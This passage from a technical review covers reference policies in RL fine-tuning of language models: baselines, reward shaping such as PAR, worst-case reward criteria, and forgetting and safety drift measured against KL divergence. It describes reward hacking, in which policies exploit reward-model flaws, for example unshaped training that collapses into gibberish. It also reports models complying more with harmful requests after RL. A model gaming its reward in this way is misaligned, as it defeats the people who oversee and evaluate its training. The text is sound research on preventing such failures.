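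Like the KL penalty with resets in the previous section, OAPL limits drift only between replacements.

### Keeping the reference's answers up to date in BASIS

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, keep the original reference but change how the algorithm uses its answers as training proceeds. They start from the success rate that the best KL-penalised policy would have:

$$V_\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]}.$$

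For the problem with a 25% success rate and $\beta = 0.5$, this is 0.71. It is higher than A\*-PO's 0.48 because it does not subtract the KL penalty.

BASIS treats $\beta$ as a measure of progress. For the same problem, $V_\beta$ is 0.29 when $\beta$ is 5, close to the starting success rate, and almost 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1. At each training step, the algorithm chooses the value of $\beta$ whose predictions best fit the current batch of rewards. The chosen value generally falls during training, so the baselines rise as the policy improves, without any new samples from the reference policy.

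Each problem has only one new answer per step, so BASIS also uses the rewards of other problems in the batch. For rewards of 0 or 1, its formula amounts to multiplying each prediction by

$$\frac{\sum_j r_j/(1-V_j)}{\sum_j V_j/(1-V_j)},$$

where the sums leave out the problem itself. If the predictions are all 0.5 and the model solves 60% of the other problems, the factor is 1.2 and the baseline rises to 0.6. Problems with high predicted success count most, because their rewards vary least relative to their predicted value.

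To test the baselines, Gong and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model partway through training and estimated its true success rates from 256 answers per problem. BASIS had a mean squared error 69% lower than REINFORCE++, which uses the batch average as the baseline for every problem. Its error was also lower than that of group averages over eight answers. In training, BASIS performed close to the group methods in much less time and often outperformed methods that sample one answer per problem. This training time doesn't include generating the initial reference answers.

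The reference still has some influence at the extremes. If its answers to a problem were all right or all wrong, $V_\beta$ stays at 1 or 0 for every $\beta$, and BASIS sets the baseline to zero. Gong and colleagues call this choice conservative. But for a problem that the reference always solved, a baseline of zero gives every correct answer an advantage of 1. If the current policy solves it 95% of the time, the average squared advantage is 0.95, compared with about 0.05 if the baseline were the true success rate.

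## When does comparison with the reference change what is optimised?

If the reward is fixed and the reference policy is frozen, subtracting the reference's average score on each prompt does not change which policy is optimal, just as subtracting a baseline does not change the average update. The comparison changes what is optimised only if the difference goes through a nonlinear operation. Researchers have used two such operations: a function that flattens out when the policy scores far above the reference, and a minimum over several possible rewards.

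### A comparison that stays linear

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, use the plain difference between each new answer's score and a baseline. Before RL starts, the supervised model writes several answers to every training prompt, and their mean score is the baseline for that prompt. PPO maximises the difference with the usual KL penalty.

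Shen and colleagues argue that this does more than reduce variance. For rewards of 0 or 1, suppose the reward model accepts a bad answer with probability $e_0$ and rejects a good one with probability $e_1$. In their theorem, the expected contrastive reward contains the factor $1-e_0-e_1$, from which they conclude that the method gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But the ordinary reward has the same property. If the policy answers well with probability $p$, its expected reward is

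$$p(1-e_1)+(1-p)e_0 = e_0 + (1-e_0-e_1)\,p,$$

and the gradient of this is already $(1-e_0-e_1)\nabla p$. Subtracting the reference's score removes only constants.

The method still beat ordinary PPO on four test sets with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with wins exceeding losses by 6 to 28 percentage points. People judged the pairs on which GPT-4 was undecided. Since the objective is the same, the gain must come from how training runs. For example, PPO's critic no longer has to learn how high the reward model's scores tend to be on each prompt.

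The PPO implementation also divides rewards by their running standard deviation, which may matter. Suppose rewards vary with a standard deviation of 2 between prompts and 1 within a prompt, or about 2.2 overall. Subtracting the reference's mean leaves little more than the variation within prompts, so dividing by the new standard deviation makes reward differences within a prompt about twice as large as before. Unless the KL penalty is scaled up by the same factor, this has about the same effect as halving $\beta$.

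### A reward that flattens out

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the difference through a sigmoid. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high proxy reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. The reward is

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

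where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer from the supervised model. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, on the assumption that a person prefers the first with probability $\sigma$ of the difference in scores (the Bradley-Terry model). PAR's reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference's. With several reference answers, PAR averages these probabilities.

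*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that uses the logarithm of the same quantity, $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$. The derivation starts from the aim of sampling only the original model's good answers, where an answer is good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. By Bayes' rule, the target policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(\text{good}\mid y)$. The optimum under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$ for a reward $u$, so with $\beta=1$ the two match if $u(y)=\log p(\text{good}\mid y)$. Other values of $\beta$ make the preference for good answers stronger or weaker.

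The slopes below show how much one more point of raw reward is worth at different leads over the reference:

| Lead over the reference | PAR reward | Slope of PAR | Slope of log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Suppose a good answer scores 4 points above the reference and a nonsensical one that exploits the reward model scores 12 points above it. The nonsensical answer's raw reward is 8 points higher than the good answer's, but its PAR reward is only 0.018 higher.

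PAR still ranks the answers to any one prompt in the same order, because the sigmoid always increases, so a policy that maximised it perfectly would still choose the nonsense. But PAR changes how training weighs one gain against another. A policy that always leads the reference by 1 has a lower average raw lead than one that leads by 5 half the time and trails by 2 the other half (1 against 1.5), but a higher average PAR reward (0.73 against 0.56). Further gains also count for less against the KL penalty as the lead grows. With the $\beta=0.005$ that Fu and colleagues used, the penalty is as strong as $\beta=0.02$ would be with the raw reward when the policy ties with the reference, and as strong as $\beta=0.28$ when it leads by 4.

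PAR's reward flattens rather late. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probabilities matched a separate judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward lead of only 1.4 over the reference, where PAR's slope is still 0.16.

### How well PAR worked

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts. They compared its answers with the supervised model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The win rates include a correction for answer length:

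| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

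Unshaped training ended in gibberish. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one such model wrote of "celestial gardens" and "captivating cosmic threads".

The 0.1% exaggerates PAR's practical gain, since an engineer would have stopped the run before it collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the win rate high for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops. When they trained for a second pass, PAR's win rate held up, while the win rates of its two closest competitors fell.

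On a second dataset, PPO with the raw reward also collapsed with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while PAR remained stable with both. Neither collapsed with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Direct preference optimization, which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model, was competitive on this kind of data.

### Is it the bound or the anchor?

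Min-max rescaling keeps rewards between 0 and 1 without any reference, and it scored only 3.8 points below PAR. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require a comparison with the supervised model. But bounding the reward isn't enough, because clipping also bounds it and failed completely.

A plausible explanation is the weight of the KL penalty. If raw rewards span 20 points, rescaling divides them by 20, which is equivalent to raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1. In separate runs with the unshaped reward, Fu and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Clipping leaves the slope at 1 for rewards within the limits, so the penalty stays as weak as before. The limits also rise with the policy's average reward.

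The reference does matter once the reward passes through a sigmoid. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without subtracting the reference score, gave much worse results than PAR with a single reference answer. Ten reference answers were no better than one. Fu and colleagues point out that the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, so the difference between its scores and the reference scores begins near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. If typical answers to a prompt scored 6, the uncentred sigmoid would have a slope of 0.0025 there, a hundredth of PAR's slope at zero.

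Such offsets are common because training on pairs never fixes the zero point of the scores, as Wang and colleagues explain. Adding the same number to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. These offsets do not affect a linear objective, but a sigmoid turns them into arbitrary differences in slope between prompts.

Comparing with any answer to the same prompt would remove the offset, even if the answer came from the current policy. But with answers from the current policy, the average lead would stay near zero however much the policy improved, and the reward would never flatten out. Freezing the reference makes the slope fall as the policy's lead grows. The experiments compare centred with uncentred rewards, but not a frozen reference with a moving one, so they support centring more directly than anchoring.

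PAR helped less under GRPO. With the Llama model, the unshaped version's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% late in training, while PAR's ended near 62%. With Qwen, the unshaped version finished slightly ahead, at 84% to PAR's 81%. Fu and colleagues suspect that PAR works largely by stabilising PPO's critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes as well, because it reverses much of the flattening. Suppose four answers lead the reference by 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. Their PAR rewards lie between 0.95 and 1.00, but GRPO stretches them out again:

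| Lead | GRPO advantage, raw reward | GRPO advantage, PAR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.34 | −1.64 |
| 4 | −0.45 | +0.04 |
| 5 | +0.45 | +0.68 |
| 6 | +1.34 | +0.92 |

The best answer has a smaller advantage than before, but the updates are about as large overall as if the reward had never flattened.

### How a weak or uneven reference reweights prompts

Since the slope depends on the policy's lead over the reference, the reference's score on each prompt determines how much that prompt counts. Suppose the reference is a supervised model that writes good prose and poor code. After some training, the policy leads it by 4 points on code, though its programs are only decent, and matches it on prose. Under PAR, a point gained on prose is then worth 14 times as much as a point gained on code. Training therefore puts less weight on code because the reference was bad at it, even though code may have more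 room for improvement.

PAR's slope is just as small when the policy trails the reference by 4 points, so if fine-tuning has made the policy much worse on some prompts, PAR provides hardly any incentive to improve it there. The log-sigmoid's slope instead approaches 1 for answers far below the reference, so training concentrates on the prompts where the policy does worst. This makes the log-sigmoid closer to conservatism in the sense of a minimum level of performance, although it doesn't guarantee one.

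Wang and colleagues treat the reference level as a setting to choose. They recommend the score of a good answer that the model can reach and the reward model can still judge reliably. For helpfulness, they drew 64 answers per prompt from the supervised model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". If the reference is too weak, the transformed reward flattens out before the answers are any good. If the policy never reaches the reference, the log-sigmoid stays almost linear and the transformation has little effect.

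The log-sigmoid is also useful for combining goals. If one answer has a 0.9 probability of beating its reference on helpfulness and the same probability on harmlessness, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, their raw scores have the same sum, but the sum of the log-sigmoids is higher for the first. If the two judgements are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability of beating both references, and that probability is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. In tests with a small PaLM 2 model, Wang and colleagues got better results with summed log-sigmoids than with raw rewards at every strength of the KL penalty.

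This is hard to reconcile with the 47.6% that Fu and colleagues report for the same transformation. They tested it at a single, very weak KL penalty, whereas Wang and colleagues compared whole ranges. The log-sigmoid also has no lower bound, so very bad answers still produce large negative rewards, which Fu and colleagues believe destabilise the critic.

### The worst case over several possible rewards

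A sigmoid limits how much a flaw in the reward model can pay, but it still relies on one reward model. The second approach considers every reward function that is consistent with the evidence. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be this set, and let $J_r(\pi)$ be the policy's average reward if $r$ is the right one. An engineer could maximise the worst case in absolute terms or relative to the reference:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} J_r(\pi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

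The reference's score no longer cancels, because it differs from one reward to another and so affects which reward is the worst. Suppose there are two possible rewards and two policies:

| Policy | Score under reward 1 | Score under reward 2 | Absolute worst case | Worst difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rival | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The absolute criterion selects the rival, which would be 0.4 worse than the reference if reward 2 is correct, while the relative criterion keeps the reference.

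The relative criterion guarantees that the chosen policy scores at least as well as the reference under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$. This is because the reference's difference from itself is zero under every reward, so the best achievable worst-case difference is at least zero. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, the new policy is therefore no worse than the reference on average. The criterion provides the third kind of conservatism, a minimum level of performance, without limiting steps or drift from the reference.

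However, the relative criterion can reject a policy whose possible gain over the reference exceeds its possible loss. Suppose another candidate scores 0.8 under reward 1, which is 0.6 above the reference, and 0.6 under reward 2, which is 0.3 below it. The relative criterion rejects this candidate because of the possible loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead compares each policy with the best policy for each reward and minimises the largest shortfall. The candidate's largest shortfall is 0.3 and the reference's is 0.6, so this criterion prefers the candidate, but it does not guarantee a result at least as good as the reference.

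### Where the guarantee comes from

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow, 2016) developed the relative criterion for a company or hospital that wants to use past data to improve on its current policy. In their version, the reward is known and the uncertainty is about how the world responds to actions, but the argument is the same.

One of their examples shows why the subtraction has to come before the minimum. A new policy earns 11 if the world is favourable and −9 if it is not, while the incumbent earns 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but a standard test rejects it because the test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the incumbent's best case, 10. The uncertainty affects both policies equally, so it cancels out when they are compared case by case. The statistical gates in the section on routing benefit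 from pairing instances for a similar reason.

The safest improvement can also be a mixture of changes. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and one change gains 1 in the first and nothing in the second, while another does the reverse. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them at random with equal probability guarantees an average gain of 0.5 in either world.

Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the effects of the incumbent's own actions as known, which is reasonable when the data come from the incumbent. This assumption makes the incumbent's score a constant, so the relative and absolute criteria select the same policy again. In simulated tests, the method kept the incumbent's actions where data were scarce and changed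 them where the model was accurate.

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls the idea relative pessimism and applies it to neural networks that learn from recorded data. An actor chooses the policy. A critic estimates action values that fit the data but make the actor look as bad as possible compared with the policy that collected the data. A weight sets how much the fit counts.

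The critic's estimate of the actor's improvement over the recorded policy can't exceed the real improvement, because the true values fit perfectly and are therefore among the critic's options. If the actor copies the recorded policy, the estimate is zero whichever values the critic chooses. The actor selects the policy with the highest estimate, so both that estimate and the real improvement are at least zero.

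The relative method works for any weight. At a weight of zero, the critic ignores the recorded rewards, so imitating the recorded policy is the safe choice. Absolute pessimism, by contrast, guarantees an improvement only if the weight is well chosen. With finite data, the relative method can perform slightly worse than the recorded policy, but this gap shrinks as the data grow, provided the weight grows more slowly than the number of records.

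Results on simulated robots show both the benefit and the limits:

| Task and source of the records | Recorded policy | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert policies | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert policies | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
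| Relocate, human demonstrations | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the human demonstrations, relative pessimism and every other method in the comparison did far worse than the people they learned from. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy network could not represent what the people did, because people may act on what they remember, whereas the network sees only the current state. If so, the second step of the proof fails, because the actor cannot copy the recorded policy.

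### Versions for language models

When rewards are learned from human comparisons, a policy's worst-case reward has to be measured relative to a baseline, such as the reference policy's reward. Otherwise, an adversary could lower the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, however large, without changing any predicted preference, and every policy's worst case would be arbitrarily bad.

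Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune the reward model as a critic that predicts human preferences while scoring the policy as little above a reference policy as possible. To keep this adversarial training stable, they use the original model with best-of-n sampling as the policy, which draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. On a summarisation task, best-of-n with the pessimistic reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model.

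Xu and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO on the pessimistic reward without any KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference but still roughly matched or beat the leading alternatives. They choose the reward first and then the policy, while Cheng and colleagues' proof uses the reverse order. The two orders can give different results with neural networks, so the proof's guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

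Other versions replace the adversary with a formula. The lowered baseline that Cao and colleagues analyse implements a game of this kind when training reuses old samples. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between an answer's internal representation in the reward model and the average representation of the supervised model's answers. Because the distance is measured from that average rather than from zero, a typical reference answer receives no penalty.

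Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider all rewards that have a given correlation $c$ with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. They fix the reference's average reward across the whole set, so the absolute and relative worst cases select the same policy. If $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, the true improvement is at least

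$$c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2},$$

in units of the true reward's standard deviation.

In the three-answer example, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a bound of $0.78c - 0.64\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is positive only if the correlation exceeds about 0.64. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, the mean of $\tilde r$ is only slightly lower, 0.72 instead of 0.78, but the second term is zero. The bound is then $0.72c$, so this policy improves on the reference for *any* positive correlation. This holds because each probability changes, relative to its starting value, in exact proportion to how far the answer's proxy reward is above or below the mean.

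### Assumptions that fail in practice

All these guarantees require the true reward to be in the set, which is hard to ensure. If the people who compared answers tended to overlook subtle errors, every reward function that fits their judgements well may fail to penalise those errors. The new policy could then score higher than the reference under every reward in the set and still make more errors.

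Enlarging the set of possible rewards leaves less room to improve on the reference. If the set contained every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the method could only return the reference itself. Any other policy makes some answer less likely, so it scores worse than the reference under the reward that gives 1 to that answer and 0 to all others. An engineer therefore has to rule out some rewards to make any improvement possible, and the guarantee holds only if the true reward is not one of them.

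Rare outputs cause a related problem. Correlation on the reference's outputs does not constrain answers the reference never gives, so Liu and colleagues' bound applies only to policies that never give them either. A language model assigns some probability to almost every text, so policies usually meet this condition formally. But if a policy makes an extremely rare answer common, the chi-squared term becomes so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

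The proofs also assume that training finds the best policy against the worst reward. In practice, adversarial training alternates between updating two networks and may find neither. Even an exact solution would protect only average performance, as with the significance test in routing.

Finally, the reference may set a low standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) objects that KL penalties limit the final policy if the reference is poor. A relative worst case doesn't limit the policy in that way, but doing at least as well as a poor reference is a weak guarantee.

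## Does staying close to the reference keep a model safe and capable?

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Engineers limit drift from the reference partly to prevent this and partly to preserve safe behaviour. There is fairly good evidence that models with low drift forget little, but the case that low drift makes a model safe is weaker, because the reference may have faults and behaviour can change a lot even when the KL divergence is small.

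### Forgetting and drift in RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks. The RL runs used GRPO without a KL penalty.

The results of RL and supervised training both depend on settings such as the learning rate, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning a new task and retaining old ones. With RL, performance on the old tasks hardly changed as the model learned the new one. With supervised training, gains on the new task came with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

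To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers used a much smaller problem. They trained a simple network to label images of clothing, and to label handwritten digits with any digit of the same parity, so "0" and "8" were both correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at labeling clothing. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, forgetting followed the same curve against KL divergence from the starting model, whichever training method they used. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

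The 96% figure comes only from this small network; for the language models it was 71%. In both cases, the divergence was the forward KL, which averages over the starting model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on prompts from the *new* task, so an engineer can monitor it without data from the old tasks.

Two further tests suggest that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm. Supervised training on digit labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than RL. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off.

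### Why RL tends to stay close

RL differs from supervised training in two obvious ways. It learns from the model's own outputs, and it can push down the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task:

| Method | Learns from current model's outputs | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting and drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Low |
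| SimPO (compares right and wrong answers) | No | Yes | High |
| Supervised training | No | No | High |

They conclude that on-policy data is what matters. The first two rows are weaker evidence about wrong answers than they seem, because the two methods differ mainly in their baseline. A baseline cancels in expectation, so both methods lower the probability of wrong answers by the same amount on average. Comparing the first two methods with the last two still supports the conclusion.

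Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the changes in percentage points were:

| Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
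| MMLU (general knowledge) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models also forgot much less during supervised training when they generated new training answers at the start of every epoch. RL therefore seems to limit forgetting mostly because it trains on the model's own samples.

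Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that, with rewards of 0 or 1, policy gradients converge to the policy closest to the starting policy among those that give only correct answers. This is the starting policy restricted to its correct answers, which a very weak KL penalty also selects.

However, the proof assumes that the model fits its current correct answers almost completely before drawing new ones, which ordinary gradient steps don't do. In the earlier example of two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the closest correct policy keeps the ratio of three to one. With small, exact gradient steps on a softmax policy, the ratio is about eight to one by the time the success rate reaches 90%, and it keeps growing. RL without a penalty therefore favours answers the model already gives, but it doesn't converge to the closest correct policy.

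Training on samples from the closest correct policy doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Chen and colleagues also trained models on correct answers sampled once from the starting model. In theory, these answers come from the correct policy closest to that model. Yet the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on them for MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. A model that trains repeatedly on a few fixed samples can evidently move far from the distribution that produced them.

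### Where drift fails to predict forgetting

Across all the models, methods and tasks for which Chen and colleagues report KL values, the correlation between drift and forgetting was only 0.52. They found that GRPO drifted less and forgot less than supervised training, but among the supervised runs more drift did not always mean more forgetting. KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. After GRPO training on Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After supervised training on its own MMLU answers, it had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points.

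Results from 2026 are also mixed. *GFT* (2026) supports the original finding. Supervised training produced the most drift and forgetting, while GRPO kept both low. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship in models that had learned new facts. Drift and forgetting were positively correlated on one dataset but often negatively correlated on another, a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so neither result is strong.

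Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that an RL-trained model had a larger KL divergence from the original model than a supervised one did, but kept more of its earlier skills. It also retained about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model had used for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised model. They tested only one 3-billion-parameter model. The RL run started from the supervised model, so the greater divergence may just reflect a second stage of training. If so, that stage apparently restored some of what supervised training had damaged.

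RL may also forget more when the new task is unfamiliar. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL preserved old behaviour when the new behaviour was close to something the policy already did, but forgot more as the new behaviour moved further away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee that KL-regularised RL barely disturbs old behaviour that is far from the new, but the guarantee assumes that the target policy explicitly includes the old behaviour.

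### A penalty on the wrong prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy because models may have seen similar data before. They trained Qwen models that process images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on each task right after learning it, and on all five at the end:

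| Method | Right after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO (their own method) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

RL caused less forgetting than supervised training, but still caused a lot. The KL penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, though its effect on final accuracy was inconsistent across model sizes.

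Luo and colleagues attribute this to where the penalty applies. Training calculates it on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how the model's answers change on prompts from *earlier* tasks. They prove that the loss of average reward on an earlier task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average KL divergence per token on the old task. It's a demanding guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, ruling out a loss of more than 0.1 requires an average divergence of at most 0.00002 per token. A penalty on new prompts does not control $\bar D$ unless the two tasks are similar.

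CPO anchors the parameters instead. It penalises further changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, so it needs no data from those tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave almost no benefit.

A fixed reference also can't protect abilities that the model gains during RL. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* tracks the success rate on each problem separately. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics, these rates peaked an average of 28.2 points above their starting values but finished 17.5 points below their peaks, leaving a net gain of 10.7 points. Replaying earlier successes reduced the loss to 4.5 points and raised the net gain to 17.6. In programming, where the original model could already solve nearly everything in 64 attempts, a KL penalty preserved most of its range of solutions. In mathematics, where the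 original model couldn't do this, the penalty allowed more forgetting than replay did.

The same experiments included a better baseline, which averaged each prompt's last 64 or 128 rewards. It raised accuracy in programming, but the model forgot much more than it did with replay, because a baseline contains no record of how the model solved a problem.

### Does safe behaviour survive?

Engineers want to preserve more than abilities such as arithmetic. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, then measured 15 aspects of behaviour unrelated to those tasks, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, stereotyping and acceptance of human correction.

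Supervised training changed the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and RL changed them by 1.53. Across 60 combinations of model and measure, supervised training clearly shifted the score in 18 and RL in three. All three RL shifts occurred in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its refusals and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but invented facts more often.

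All the RL runs used a weak KL penalty of 0.005, so this comparison can't show whether the penalty contributed. The RL runs also had lower learning rates and about half as many updates, which may explain part of the difference.

The test of the penalty itself used supervised training. Elcock and colleagues varied its strength for two of the models and counted the measures that clearly shifted, out of 112:

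| KL penalty in supervised training | Average change | Clearly shifted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 |

A strong penalty halved the drift in behaviour, but it undid both good and bad changes from supervised training, which had been about equally common. Each setting had only one run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

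Rewarding something harmless can also weaken safety. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), GRPO training on UltraFeedback, a general dataset for training helpful assistants, made models' answers much longer. The longer answers included more detailed responses to harmful requests.

A large change in behavior on rare prompts can have little effect on the average KL divergence from the reference. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a request for help with something dangerous, and the reference complies 0.1% of the time. If the trained model always complies, the KL divergence on that prompt is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which adds only about 0.0007 to the average over all prompts.

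### How the reference's faults survive

Even a policy that has reached the exact optimum under a KL penalty inherits faults from the reference. Dividing the formula for the optimal policy for one answer, $a$, by the same formula for another, $b$, gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the odds between the two answers are the same as under the reference, however strong the penalty is.

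Suppose a model writes stories about nurses and makes the nurse a woman nine times out of ten. If the reward measures only the quality of the writing, and each story with a female nurse has an equally good version with a male nurse, the optimal policy keeps the nine-to-one ratio while the writing improves. The odds would become even only if the reward for the male version were higher by $\beta\log 9$, which is 0.22 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

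The reference's blind spots persist in the same way. If the reference uses one sound method of diagnosis a thousand times less often than another, and both earn the same reward, the optimal KL-regularized policy also uses it a thousand times less often. A low KL divergence does not rule out this fault, because the divergence is measured from a reference that has the same fault.

Dropping the penalty doesn't necessarily help, because ordinary gradient steps can make such an imbalance worse, as they did in the example with two correct answers.

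The results of Elcock and colleagues are consistent with inheritance. After RL, 47 of the 60 scores were statistically equivalent to the starting model's, within a margin of five points. They conclude that RL mostly preserved the models' existing behaviour, without damaging it much or repairing it. Their tests compare scores rather than the odds of individual answers, so they don't test the formula directly.

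### When more reward means worse answers

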